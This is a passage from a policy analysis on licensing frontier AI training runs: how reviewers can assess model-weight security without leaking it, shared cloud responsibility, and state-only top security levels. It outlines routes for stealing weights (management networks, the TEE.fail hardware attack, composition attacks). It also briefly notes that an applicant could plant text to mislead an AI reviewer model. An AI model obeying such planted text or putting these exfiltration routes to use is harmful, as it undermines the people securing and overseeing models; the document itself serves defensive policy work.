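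Escorts can steer inspectors towards the best-secured parts of the site, so inspectors should choose which racks, doors and records to examine after they arrive, preferably at random. The host may have good reasons to cover a screen or limit how close inspectors get, a practice called managed access, but it shouldn't be able to choose what they examine.

What inspectors remember is harder to control, so the choice of inspectors matters. IPPAS lets the host confirm each expert, and a licence applicant could reasonably ask for the same right. The reviewer would have to limit it, for example by letting each applicant reject three people without giving a reason, because an applicant with unlimited vetoes could reject every inspector competent enough to find problems.

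## Assessing defences without learning how to defeat them

An applicant that vets every inspector still has to show them how it protects the weights. An opponent of international licensing could turn this into an argument against reviewing security at all:

1. To judge whether a site would stop the most capable states, the reviewer has to know the site's weak points.
2. Whoever knows the weak points can exploit them, or lose them to someone who will.
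3. The reviewer's staff come from its member states, some of which may want the weights.
4. So the review itself makes a theft more likely, and a thorough review is worse than a superficial one.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how states could check claims about AI development, describes a similar "transparency-security tradeoff". It warns that even a data centre's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets. A description of the centre's defences would reveal far more.

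### How far the premises hold

The first premise conflates two of the reviewer's jobs, which are to check that the applicant has built what the plan describes and to judge whether that is enough. Inspectors can time the guards or measure the bandwidth cap without knowing any weaknesses, and outcome tests show how far attackers got without showing how the site works. Only judging whether the defences are enough requires a search for weak points, and the applicant can fix many of those before anyone writes them down. The dangerous ones take years to fix, such as a chip that can't withstand a physical attack.

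Knowing the full design also helps a reviewer less when judging defences against the best attackers. An OC5 attacker may know of a flaw that neither the applicant nor the reviewer has heard of, so the reviewer could read every document and still not know whether the site would stop the attack.

The second premise is true, but it leaves out the thefts that a review prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unreviewed site has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights during the licence. A review finds flaws and cuts this to 12 percent, but if the reviewer's file leaks, the chance rises to 40 percent. If *x* is the chance of a leak, the overall chance of theft is 0.12 + 0.28*x*. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, that is about 15 percent, so the review still lowers the risk. It does more harm than good only if the chance of a leak exceeds about 29 percent. The conclusion therefore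 depends on how likely the file is to leak and how much it would help a thief, and the reviewer can reduce both.

History supports the third premise. Many of the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s were on loan from national governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as Iraq had long claimed. A licensing body could hire only from small countries without AI ambitions. That would keep out people who feel a duty to spy for a rival, but not people a rival has bribed.

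### What outsiders can safely know

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so only the key has to stay secret. Modern encryption follows this principle. Every step of AES, the standard American cipher, is public, but someone without the key would have to search at least 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible keys. Publication also lets thousands of experts look for mistakes.

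If a weight enclave met this standard, the applicant could give its plans to a rival and lose nothing. But RAND seems to advise secrecy. At SL4, the developer treats details of its weight security system as sensitive, stores the documents securely, discusses them only in secure places, and hides some monitoring systems from most employees.

A developer can keep the design of a defence secret and still follow Kerckhoffs, who was writing about what a defence may rely on, not about what its owner should publish. RAND makes a similar assumption at SL3, where testers are given the design and code. Secrecy can slow an attacker, but the reviewer shouldn't count it as one of the four independent layers that SL4 requires.

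The principle works best when the secret is small and easy to replace. An applicant can change an encryption key in minutes, but it can't change a building or an engineer's identity that quickly.

| Detail | What a thief gains from it | Time needed to change it | What the reviewer could see instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption method, approval rules, size of the bandwidth cap | Very little, if the defences work | No need to change it | – |
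| Makers and models of equipment | Which flaws to look for, which deliveries to intercept | Months or years | A list on site, with a check for shared suppliers |
| Floor plan and cable routes | Where to dig, drill or listen | Years | The plan itself, on site only |
| Guard schedules | The best hour to break in | Days | Minimum numbers on duty, measured response times |
| Names of staff with access | Whom to bribe or blackmail | Nobody can change it | Number of people in each role and how the applicant vetted them |
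| Unpatched flaws | A way in | Hours to years | Number, severity and repair dates |
| Keys and passwords | Entry | Minutes | Nothing |

A reviewer could ask every applicant which defences would fail if the whole file leaked. Applicants could still reasonably object to disclosing some details, such as engineers' names, which staff shouldn't have to worry about a foreign intelligence service learning. But an applicant that says its site would be unsafe if outsiders knew the layout has admitted a weakness, because the site's architects, builders and former guards already know the layout.

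### Verdicts, reading rooms and divided files

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to let only a verdict leave the site. Brundage and colleagues propose a less strict rule for audits, under which outsiders get summaries or redacted reports, while company boards and, in some cases, regulators get full reports. A pass or fail reveals little by itself, but spies can use a published refusal to choose which developer to attack first, and a supplier who then receives a rush order for new door locks can guess the reason. The reviewer should therefore keep a refusal quiet until the applicant has fixed the flaw or taken the weights offline. The bigger drawback of releasing only a verdict is that the officials who decide on the licence can't check it.

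A reading room allows some checking: the applicant keeps the documents on site, and a few named experts read them there and leave their notes behind. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive items, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A reading room stops anyone from stealing the whole archive, but an expert could still remember a useful detail, such as that the east loading door has no camera.

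The reviewer could also divide the file so that no one sees all of it. If four specialists each studied one of four layers of defence, a disloyal specialist could betray only that layer. But no one would compare the layers, so the specialists studying the locks and the encryption keys wouldn't notice if the same administrator controlled both. To make comparison possible, each specialist could list the suppliers, administrators and keys in their layer by code, with the same code used wherever the same one appears. A fifth person could then compare the lists and find what the layers share without learning what the codes stand for.

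Under national certification, the home government's security agency examines the site and other states accept its certificate, so the details stay inside the applicant's own country. At SL5 this discloses little new information, because RAND expects developers to need that agency's help anyway. But the other states would have to trust an agency that may want its own country's developer to win. They might also wonder whether it had concealed a flaw for its own use.

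States already accept each other's certificates for security products such as firewalls under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but since 2014 it has mostly covered only the lowest two of seven assurance levels. Governments that trust a foreign certificate for an ordinary firewall are more careful with equipment that protects their secrets, and they would probably be just as careful with a rival's SL5 certificate.

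Hardware attestation lets a reviewer check a narrow set of claims without trusting people. A chip can prove that it runs approved software without revealing anything else about the site. The proof may still help an attacker, because a fingerprint of the exact software version shows which known flaws to try. A better-designed proof would confirm only that the version is on the approved list.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes meters that developers could add to existing equipment to measure power use or network traffic, detect tampering and report remotely. Such meters can't show what a chip is computing, but this is more of a problem for detecting secret training than for assessing protection against theft, where the reviewer mainly wants to know how much data leaves. The board found no consensus that hardware checks would work between rival states, and estimates ranged from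 two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, but in this case more access also means more disclosure.

### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection by the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the treaty's rules on managed access, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present, and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has nothing to do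 with chemical weapons.

The OPCW uses the same idea in its portable analyser, which can run in a "blinded" mode that identifies only chemicals on the treaty's list. A company can therefore show that it isn't making nerve gas without revealing the recipe for a new drug.

This works because inspectors are looking for something that should not be there, and most of a company's secrets are irrelevant to the search. Some secrets at a training site are irrelevant too, so the applicant can cover screens that show training methods, and nobody needs to read the weights. But the inspectors have to assess the defences, which are also what a thief would most like to see. If the applicant covers the network diagram, it can't show by other means that the network is safe.

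No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has never been tested in a real dispute in the setting where it is hardest to apply.

### Proving that two warheads match

The problem is even more acute in nuclear disarmament. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector wants to know that the object in a crate is a real warhead and not a dummy, but a measurement good enough to tell the difference could also reveal how to build a warhead.

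One answer is an information barrier, a computer between the detector and the inspector that reduces the measurement to a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. But neither side wants to trust a machine that the other had access to last. The host fears that it could secretly store the measurement, and the inspector fears that it could show green whatever the detector measures.

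*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) describes a way to avoid using the computer. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else, and the paper explains its version with marbles.

Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each. She wants to convince Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him what it is. She puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets, out of his sight. Bob chooses at random which bucket goes with which cup, pours each cup into its bucket and counts the marbles in each bucket. Both buckets now hold 100, so Bob learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

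If Alice is cheating and the second cup holds only 30, she can prepare one bucket with 63 marbles and the other with 70. But Bob chooses the pairing, so half the time he will count 107 and 93. If they repeat the game with fresh buckets, a cheating Alice has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, chance of getting through five rounds and about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through ten.

For warheads, the marbles are neutrons. A beam passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through, which are fewer where the object is denser. The host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the count that would bring a genuine warhead's total to a fixed number, say 5,000. Every detector behind a genuine warhead then shows about 5,000, with some random noise, and neither the total nor the noise contains information about the warhead's design. If the host has replaced a dense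 part with something lighter, some counts come out too high.

Glaser and his colleagues tested the design in computer simulations, and in 2016 an experiment with steel and aluminium cubes showed that the basic method works. The detectors have no electronics in which either side could hide anything. But the protocol only compares objects, so the inspector still needs one warhead known to be real, perhaps picked at random from a deployed missile.

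### Can anyone prove that a site resists OC5?

These protocols can't prove that a site resists OC5, even though the question has a yes-or-no answer in principle. They can show that a site matches a reference, but nobody has a reference site known to resist OC5. Experts also disagree about what would qualify, and some of those RAND consulted thought that no system would.

A zero-knowledge protocol also can't establish that a site is secure, because it only conceals a proof that someone already has. An applicant has no proof that its site resists OC5. Such a proof would have to rule out every successful attack, including those that only one intelligence service knows about. A single successful attack is enough to prove a site insecure, and a tester could in theory prove that such an attack exists without revealing it.

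Narrower claims are better candidates:

- Every chip in the enclave runs software from the approved list.
- No more than 20 accounts can copy the weights.
- The outgoing traffic last month stayed below the cap.
- The network settings haven't changed since the last inspection.

An applicant could prove the second of these by depositing a sealed digital fingerprint of its access list and then showing, without revealing any names, that the list has at most 20 entries. The proof would still be valid if the applicant had left an account off the list, so inspectors would still have to compare the list with the accounts on the machines.

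RAND's SL5 measures include formal verification of key hardware, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires. The applicant could demonstrate that such a proof exists without revealing the design, but would still have to show that the factory built the chip as designed and that the specification left nothing out.

A more promising way to use the warhead protocol would be to create the missing reference. States could jointly build a reference enclave that contains no valuable weights, let their best hackers attack it for a year, and publish and fix every flaw they found. Applicants would then have to prove only that their own enclaves match the repaired design. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and the reviewer would need few secrets. But sites would still differ in their staff, suppliers and surroundings. A state that found a flaw and kept it secret could also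 use it against every site that copied the design.

The reviewer could also load an AI model into a sealed machine, let it study the applicant's full design, take out a one-word verdict and erase the rest. This would use confidential computing, which can let two parties run code that both have approved on data that neither shows the other. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar role for a mutually trusted AI system in testing models, but say that it would need favourable advances in AI. The applicant might plant text in its documents to mislead the model, and explaining why a licence was refused would reveal some of the secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that confidential computing can withstand every state's capabilities, so the machine itself might fail. The verdict could be a useful second opinion at SL3, but at SL5 it would depend on the same kind of chip security that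 the reviewer was trying to assess.

### The reviewer as a target

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague. Their rented car, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Dutch expelled the men and made the case public that October, but Russia called the trip routine.

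Russia was a member of the OPCW and had a right to see much of its work, but it still tried to get more. According to the Dutch, the officers had also planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez was working for the OPCW. A licensing body would therefore have to protect its outside laboratories, translators and auditors as well as its own offices.

Intelligence services also try to place people inside such bodies. In 2022 the Netherlands turned away a man who had come to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. He was travelling as a Brazilian, but the Dutch said he was a Russian intelligence officer who had spent years building a false identity. An intelligence service willing to wait years could have a young researcher with a good degree apply to an AI licensing body in the same way.

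How well the reviewer must protect its files depends on who could use them. If a file would let an OC4 operation succeed at a site that would otherwise stop every operation below OC5, the reviewer has to keep that file from OC4 attackers. Otherwise, stealing the file from the reviewer becomes the easiest way into the site. A body that held such files on five developers would also be a better target than any one of those developers.

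RAND's weight security levels are poorly suited to protecting security plans, because a complete set of plans is small enough to be copied out quickly even under a tight bandwidth cap. RAND's levels for algorithmic secrets fit better, since a training method is similarly small. But one of those levels, ISL5, rules out routine sharing with foreign staff, so an international body can't meet it while doing its job.

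The best protection is for the reviewer to hold very little. The applicant could keep the full file in a safe on its own site, sealed by both parties, while the reviewer kept only a digital fingerprint of it. Experts could return to the file and use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it. A thief who broke into the reviewer's offices would find only verdicts, dates and fingerprints. In a dispute, though, the applicant or the host state could lock the experts out, so the licence would have to treat that as grounds for suspension.

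### The European Commission's request

The European Commission is the nearest real case of a multinational regulator collecting such files. Until 2 August 2026, it relied on technical discussions with developers of the most advanced AI models. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls these discussions a "first tool of choice". On that date the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against these developers, and later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the first regulatory move under the act.

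The Commission sent the security questions to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Other reports give different counts. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), so the Commission could receive descriptions of both American and Chinese defences.

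The Commission's questions cover much of what a security plan would. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which retells a report by the news site Euractiv, lists cybersecurity, the protection of physical infrastructure and measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model among the topics. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators and how they act on the evaluators' advice. Unlike a licensing body, the Commission is asking about models that companies may already have trained, and companies don't need its approval to start the next training run.

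Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Recital 167 includes trade secrets, national security interests and classified information in what must be protected. A licensing body could adopt these rules almost unchanged, though it would have to define "adequate" by specifying the kind of attacker its cybersecurity must withstand.

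More detailed rules apply once the European Commission evaluates a model or starts proceedings that could lead to a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider the experts' business ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't require a security clearance or specify how good the protocols must be.

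A developer facing a fine may see the evidence against it. The Commission removes business secrets from the documents it gives the developer, and normally lets only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the full file. It may make them read some or all of the file at its premises, and in exceptional cases it can withhold documents even from them. An international reviewer would need a similar procedure for appeals, especially if it refused a licence because of a warning from a member state's intelligence service.

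These safeguards are mainly designed to keep secrets from business rivals. The Commission sends and receives documents digitally unless exceptional circumstances make that impossible or exceedingly difficult, in which case registered post takes priority over hand delivery. That order is sensible for a commercial contract, but it should be reversed for the floor plan of an SL5 site, with hand delivery as the first choice and digital transmission as the last.

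A file is also more likely to leak when more people can read it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If the yearly risk per person is 1 percent, as assumed earlier for training methods, a file that all 40 could read would have a 33 percent chance of leaking within a year, compared with 5 percent for a file with five readers.

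The Commission may do more than review documents. It is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but has given no details. If it tests the models on the developers' systems, a break-in at the Commission would expose mainly test results. If it keeps copies of the weights, its test environments need the same security level as the training site.

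The regulation already allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, if the evaluation calls for it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is reasonable, because a developer that watched a test could learn how to pass it. But RAND's SL4 measures bar third parties from the weights and require a record of everyone who enters the protected area, without exceptions. A spy who gained control of an evaluator's unlogged account could use an employee's level of access without leaving a record. The Commission and the developer could keep the log but encrypt it so that neither could read it alone, and open it together if someone suspected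 a theft.

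## Dividing the duty between the developer and the cloud host

An applicant can show a reviewer only what it knows, and another company may handle part of its security. Many developers rent data centres instead of building them. The cloud host then employs the guards, buys the chips and repairs the machines, so a reviewer that examined only the developer would miss much of what protects the weights.

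### How cloud companies split the work

Cloud companies divide security with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The host protects the buildings, the machines and the software that divides each machine among customers, while the customer protects its own data, logins, settings and programs. The host is therefore responsible if a burglar steals a server, but not if a customer puts a database online without a password. The division depends on the service. A company that rents bare machines has to secure the operating system itself, while one that rents a finished email service doesn't.

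The standard split works well for a customer that rents a few machines among thousands. The host treats all customers alike and doesn't need to know what they are running. A frontier developer may instead take over a whole building, choose the equipment and install its own software directly on the machines, so the split no longer describes who does what. More than two companies may also be involved. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI uses them.

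Developers also use several hosts at once. OpenAI has signed contracts for computing power with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, among others. If three hosts each held a full copy of a model and each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. A single training run can also span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model across them, and warn that attackers could target such links. Where the sites belong to different hosts, the cable between them may belong to a telecoms company that is not a party to either host's contract with the developer.

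The developer also can't keep the host's staff away from the machines. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and somebody has to open the rack and replace the part. The SL5 draft's escort rule requires someone to accompany these technicians, which could be a full-time job for several people in a large building.

### Who does what in one run

Suppose a developer rents a whole building for one training run. The host owns the chips and the building, and the developer installs its own training software. The duties might divide as follows.

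| Duty | Who controls it | Who can prove it | Where a gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building access | The host, using a staff list from the developer | The host, from its door logs | The list still includes people who have left the developer |
| Hardware supply | The manufacturer and the host | The host, by testing samples | The host buys for speed and price, and the developer never sees the delivery |
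| Firmware | The manufacturer writes it, the host installs it | The chip, through hardware attestation | Network cards and storage controllers may offer no such proof |
| Network exits | The developer for training traffic, the host for its management network | Both together | Each assumes that the other watches the management network |
| Encryption keys | The developer, if it runs its own key server | The developer | The host's backup service keeps a spare key |
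| Training code | The developer | The developer | The host's drivers and monitoring tools run on the same machines |
| Staff vetting | Each company for its own employees | Each company for its own employees | Nobody vets the cooling contractor |
| Monitoring | The host sees the building, the developer sees the software | Both, by comparing logs | A theft looks routine in each company's log |
| Incident response | The host can cut cables and power, the developer can stop the run and withdraw keys | Both, in a joint drill | Each waits for the other to confirm the alarm |

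The management network is the most worrying entry. The host needs it to restart machines whose main software has crashed, so it runs separately from the training network and reaches the small controllers inside each server. Those controllers can install firmware, and Guo and Tomlinson note that firmware can survive a full reinstall of the operating system. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, also lists management networks as a way to get weights out. It ranks weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for among the most urgent to fix.

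Monitoring can fail even if both companies do it well. For example, a technician could replace a faulty storage drive and keep the old one. The host would log an ordinary repair, and the developer would log an ordinary drive failure. Someone would have to compare both logs with the record of destroyed drives to notice that the old drive is missing from it.

A reviewer should therefore ask which one company is responsible for each duty, including the shared ones, and ask for the contract that binds it. The purchasing controls in the SL5 draft similarly require contracts to identify who is responsible for security and to pass the requirements down to subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues extend the checks to suppliers four or five steps removed. The contract should also require the host to let the reviewer's inspectors into the building, because the host has made no commitment to the reviewer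 and could otherwise turn them away.

### How far a developer can distrust its host

Confidential computing could make much of this division matter less, because the host would handle only encrypted weights. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and places them in the host's storage.
2. A chip uses hardware attestation to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.
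3. The developer's key server checks the proof and sends a key that only this chip can use.
4. The chip shuts the host's software out of part of its memory, then decrypts the weights there and computes with them.
5. It encrypts whatever has to leave before letting the host back in.

An administrator who copied every file on the host's disks would get nothing readable.

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to control which memory is closed off, so that even an administrator with full rights over the server can't override it. Current chips fall short of this, partly because the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the main processor, which the host administers.

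Current chips' lack of protection against physical attack also matters more here, because the host's technicians have physical access to the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server places a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They used it to extract keys that hardware attestation relies on. With such keys, a dishonest host could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the developer's key server would send it the key that decrypts the weights.

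A host could also export the weights using only approved software. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of weights into a working area, and another sends the contents of the working area out as a result. Each is harmless alone, but running them in that order exports the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no defence against it in current chips. They see two promising remedies. Firmware could refuse to run operations except in an approved sequence, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer could merge small operations into larger ones and check that the larger ones don't leak data, alone or in any combination. Merging doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to write, and the drafters don't know whether either remedy is practical for training.

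Even a perfect chip would shift some of the developer's trust from the host to the manufacturer, which signs the firmware. A reviewer could reasonably accept that confidential computing stops a host administrator working remotely, but at SL4 and above, the technology shouldn't yet excuse the host from its own security duties.

### Three ways to write the licence

A licence could make the developer responsible for everything, make the developer and host jointly responsible, or let the developer rely on a separate certificate for the host's facility. To compare these options, suppose the developer fully complies with its security plan, but an intruder exploits a flaw in the host's remote-administration software, installs altered firmware and copies a saved model through the management network.

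| Licence design | Who looks for the flaw beforehand | What the reviewer can do afterwards | The host's other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer answers for everything | The developer, with whatever access its contract allows | Suspend the developer, but not give orders to the host | Stay exposed until the host repairs the flaw |
| Joint licence | The reviewer, the developer and the host | Demand the host's logs and order repairs | Hear from the reviewer, if they also hold licences |
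| Facility certificate | The reviewer, once for all customers | Suspend the certificate | All lose it on the same day |

Making the developer answer for everything is simple, and it gives the developer a strong reason to choose its host carefully. A customer that fills a whole building can also demand more from the host than an ordinary one can. But this developer would lose its licence over a flaw in software that it may never have had permission to examine. The host would lose much less, since standard cloud contracts often cap what it owes at about a year's fees. It would therefore have less reason to look for the flaw, even though it is best able to fix it.

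A joint licence penalises the company responsible for the flaw. But because both companies face the same penalty, each will blame the other, and the reviewer would have to settle the dispute using logs that the companies control. Assigning each duty to a named company in advance would prevent some of these disputes. A joint licence is also slow, because a host with five customers would go through five reviews of the same site security.

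The facility certificate solves that problem. US government cloud approval already works this way. Once FedRAMP has approved a service, agencies can reuse the security assessment instead of repeating it, though each agency still decides whether to accept the risk and has to secure its own part. If a thorough site review takes 1,000 days of work, five separate reviews take 5,000. The reviewer could spend 2,000 days on a single, much deeper review and still save 3,000.

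Sharing a host also concentrates the risk. Suppose each host has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. If five developers use five independent hosts, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6 percent, but each breach exposes only one developer. If all five share a host, the chance is 2 percent, but a breach exposes them all. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.1 either way. The shared host is worse if losing five models to the same thief does more than five times the harm of losing one, or if holding five models attracts stronger attackers. After a breach, the reviewer would also have to halt five runs at once or let them continue at a site it knew to be flawed, and it would be under great pressure to let them continue.

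### Storm-0558: a customer notices first

In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's cloud. The government edition of Microsoft's email service had FedRAMP approval at the time. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts.

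When someone logs in to a cloud service, the host's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and could make its own tokens. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made the email service accept it for businesses and governments too, so the group could open almost any mailbox on the service.

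It entered the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the breach on 15 June. Its analysts had written their own alarm, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department hadn't bought that licence and learned of the breach from Microsoft on 23 June. It couldn't look back at what the intruders had done, because Microsoft hadn't collected those records for customers without the licence.

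Microsoft needed ten days after the State Department's warning to work out that the intruders were forging tokens. It then investigated 46 theories of how they had got the key. That September it published a probable explanation. It soon realised it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but took six months to correct the statement. When the board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had got the key.

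The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other large hosts had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues and checks incoming ones against the record, which exposes a forgery even if its signature is valid. The board also found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices. A host could therefore comply without the protection that would have stopped this attack.

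The email case shows how little a customer can infer from a host's certificate about the systems behind it, such as the one that issues logins. It doesn't show how likely a theft of weights is, because an email service open to the internet is much easier to reach than a weight enclave. But if the host's login system can open the enclave, someone with a forged login can open it too. The developer should therefore run its own login system and keep its own keys for the enclave.

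The licence should also require the host to share its access logs with developers, and require developers to review them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies provide such logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months. It recommends keeping records of access to signing keys until at least two years after a key expires. It also proposes special reviews of FedRAMP-approved services after serious incidents, and a yearly government check of which protections each large host uses. The results of the yearly check would be published and would name companies that refuse to answer. A licensing body could adopt both the special reviews and the yearly check, but it should withhold any details that would help a thief.

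With these additions, a facility certificate would probably be enough for a run at SL3. At SL4 and above, the reviewer would do better to use the certificate for the building and hardware supply, and license the developer and host jointly for the duties they share.

### The American attempt to bind data centre operators

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government tried to set security conditions for cloud hosts around the world by controlling access to American chips. It did so through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule had three parts: a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips, changes to a programme for approved data centres,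 and new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Validated End User programme for approved data centres comes closest to a facility certificate. An operator that passes the government's review can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI diffusion rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It drew on FedRAMP's strictest level for the operators' cybersecurity. An operator that ignored the conditions risked losing its supply of chips, which would hurt it far more than most fines.

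Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three paragraphs of one supplement, according to BIS's *advanced compute resources*. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so nobody learned whether the conditions would have worked.

BIS promised a replacement. Meanwhile, the older chip controls stayed in force, and the government set conditions for each deal. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Work on a general standard has moved to NIST, whose draft doesn't assign duties to developers or hosts.

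Chip export rules are useful to a licensing body because they can impose conditions on a host before it has anything worth stealing. But the exporting state controls those rules. If a licence relied on one country's export rules to set conditions on hosts, it could lose those conditions after an election.

### When host and developer answer to different states

IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many new data centres outside the West, and it considers those centres especially vulnerable. An American developer might then train a model in a foreign company's building, under the laws of the country where the building stands.

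A government with authority over the cloud host could order it to admit an intelligence service and say nothing to the developer. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, obliges organisations to support intelligence work. The problem also arises with American hosts, because the 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities, with legal process, demand data that American providers hold abroad. A European developer that rents from an American host in Europe therefore has to consider demands from two governments.

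Duties that two companies could divide by contract are harder to divide when the companies are in different countries. Privacy law may stop the host from sending its technicians' records abroad for vetting. The developer's government may forbid the developer to show the host how the enclave works. After a breach, police in the host's country might seal the machines as evidence while the developer's government wants the weights deleted.

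The developer can reduce its exposure by keeping its key server at home. If it loses confidence in the host, it can refuse to release keys, which makes the encrypted copies in the building useless to anyone who doesn't already have a key. But a host state that controls the building can still attack the running machines with any equipment it likes.

The reviewer should therefore count the host state among the possible attackers, even if that state has signed the licensing agreement. The reviewer could ask it to promise not to compel access, to admit inspectors and to let the developer remove or erase its equipment. These promises would be useful, but nobody could be sure that an intelligence service would keep them, so they shouldn't replace a technical defence at SL4 or SL5. Until chips can withstand physical attack, a run that needs those levels is safer in a country whose government the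 developer already has to trust. Restricting such runs to those countries would take business from states without leading developers, and some would see it as a way to keep the most valuable data centres in the United States and China. The reviewer could reduce the effect by accepting foreign hosts for runs at SL3 and reconsidering the limit as chips improve.

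## Would the highest level leave only state-backed projects?

If SL5 training runs are safest in countries whose governments the developers already have to trust, those governments gain a say in who trains the most capable models. Their influence may be greater still, because SL5 seems to require things that only states control, such as intelligence files, secret encryption equipment and the power to arrest spies. If so, only state-backed projects can reach SL5, and a reviewer that demanded it would prevent all other projects from training frontier models.

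Opponents of licensing could use this argument to show that strict security hands AI to governments, while supporters of a state project could use it to recommend one.

### What a private developer can't buy

RAND (2024) judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected it to require help from national security agencies. The report left out measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the rest required development work rather than a scientific breakthrough.

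The SL5 draft aims to get as far as possible without that assistance, so it shows where the assistance would matter. The first three rows below come from the draft, and the others add help that a government could give against spies and hackers.

| Need | What a developer can do alone | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Have staff fill in a private version of the government's clearance form, interview them and their references, and rescreen the top tier every 13 months | Checks against intelligence files and other closed records |
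| Links between sites | Use two encryption devices, validated to a public American standard | Devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), which only the government and its contractors can get |
| Chips | Keep lists of approved suppliers and test samples | Access to the Trusted Foundry programme, a set of vetted suppliers for government work |
| Warning | Watch its own network | Intelligence about planned attacks |
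| Testing | Hire the best private team | Attacks by state hackers with secret software flaws |
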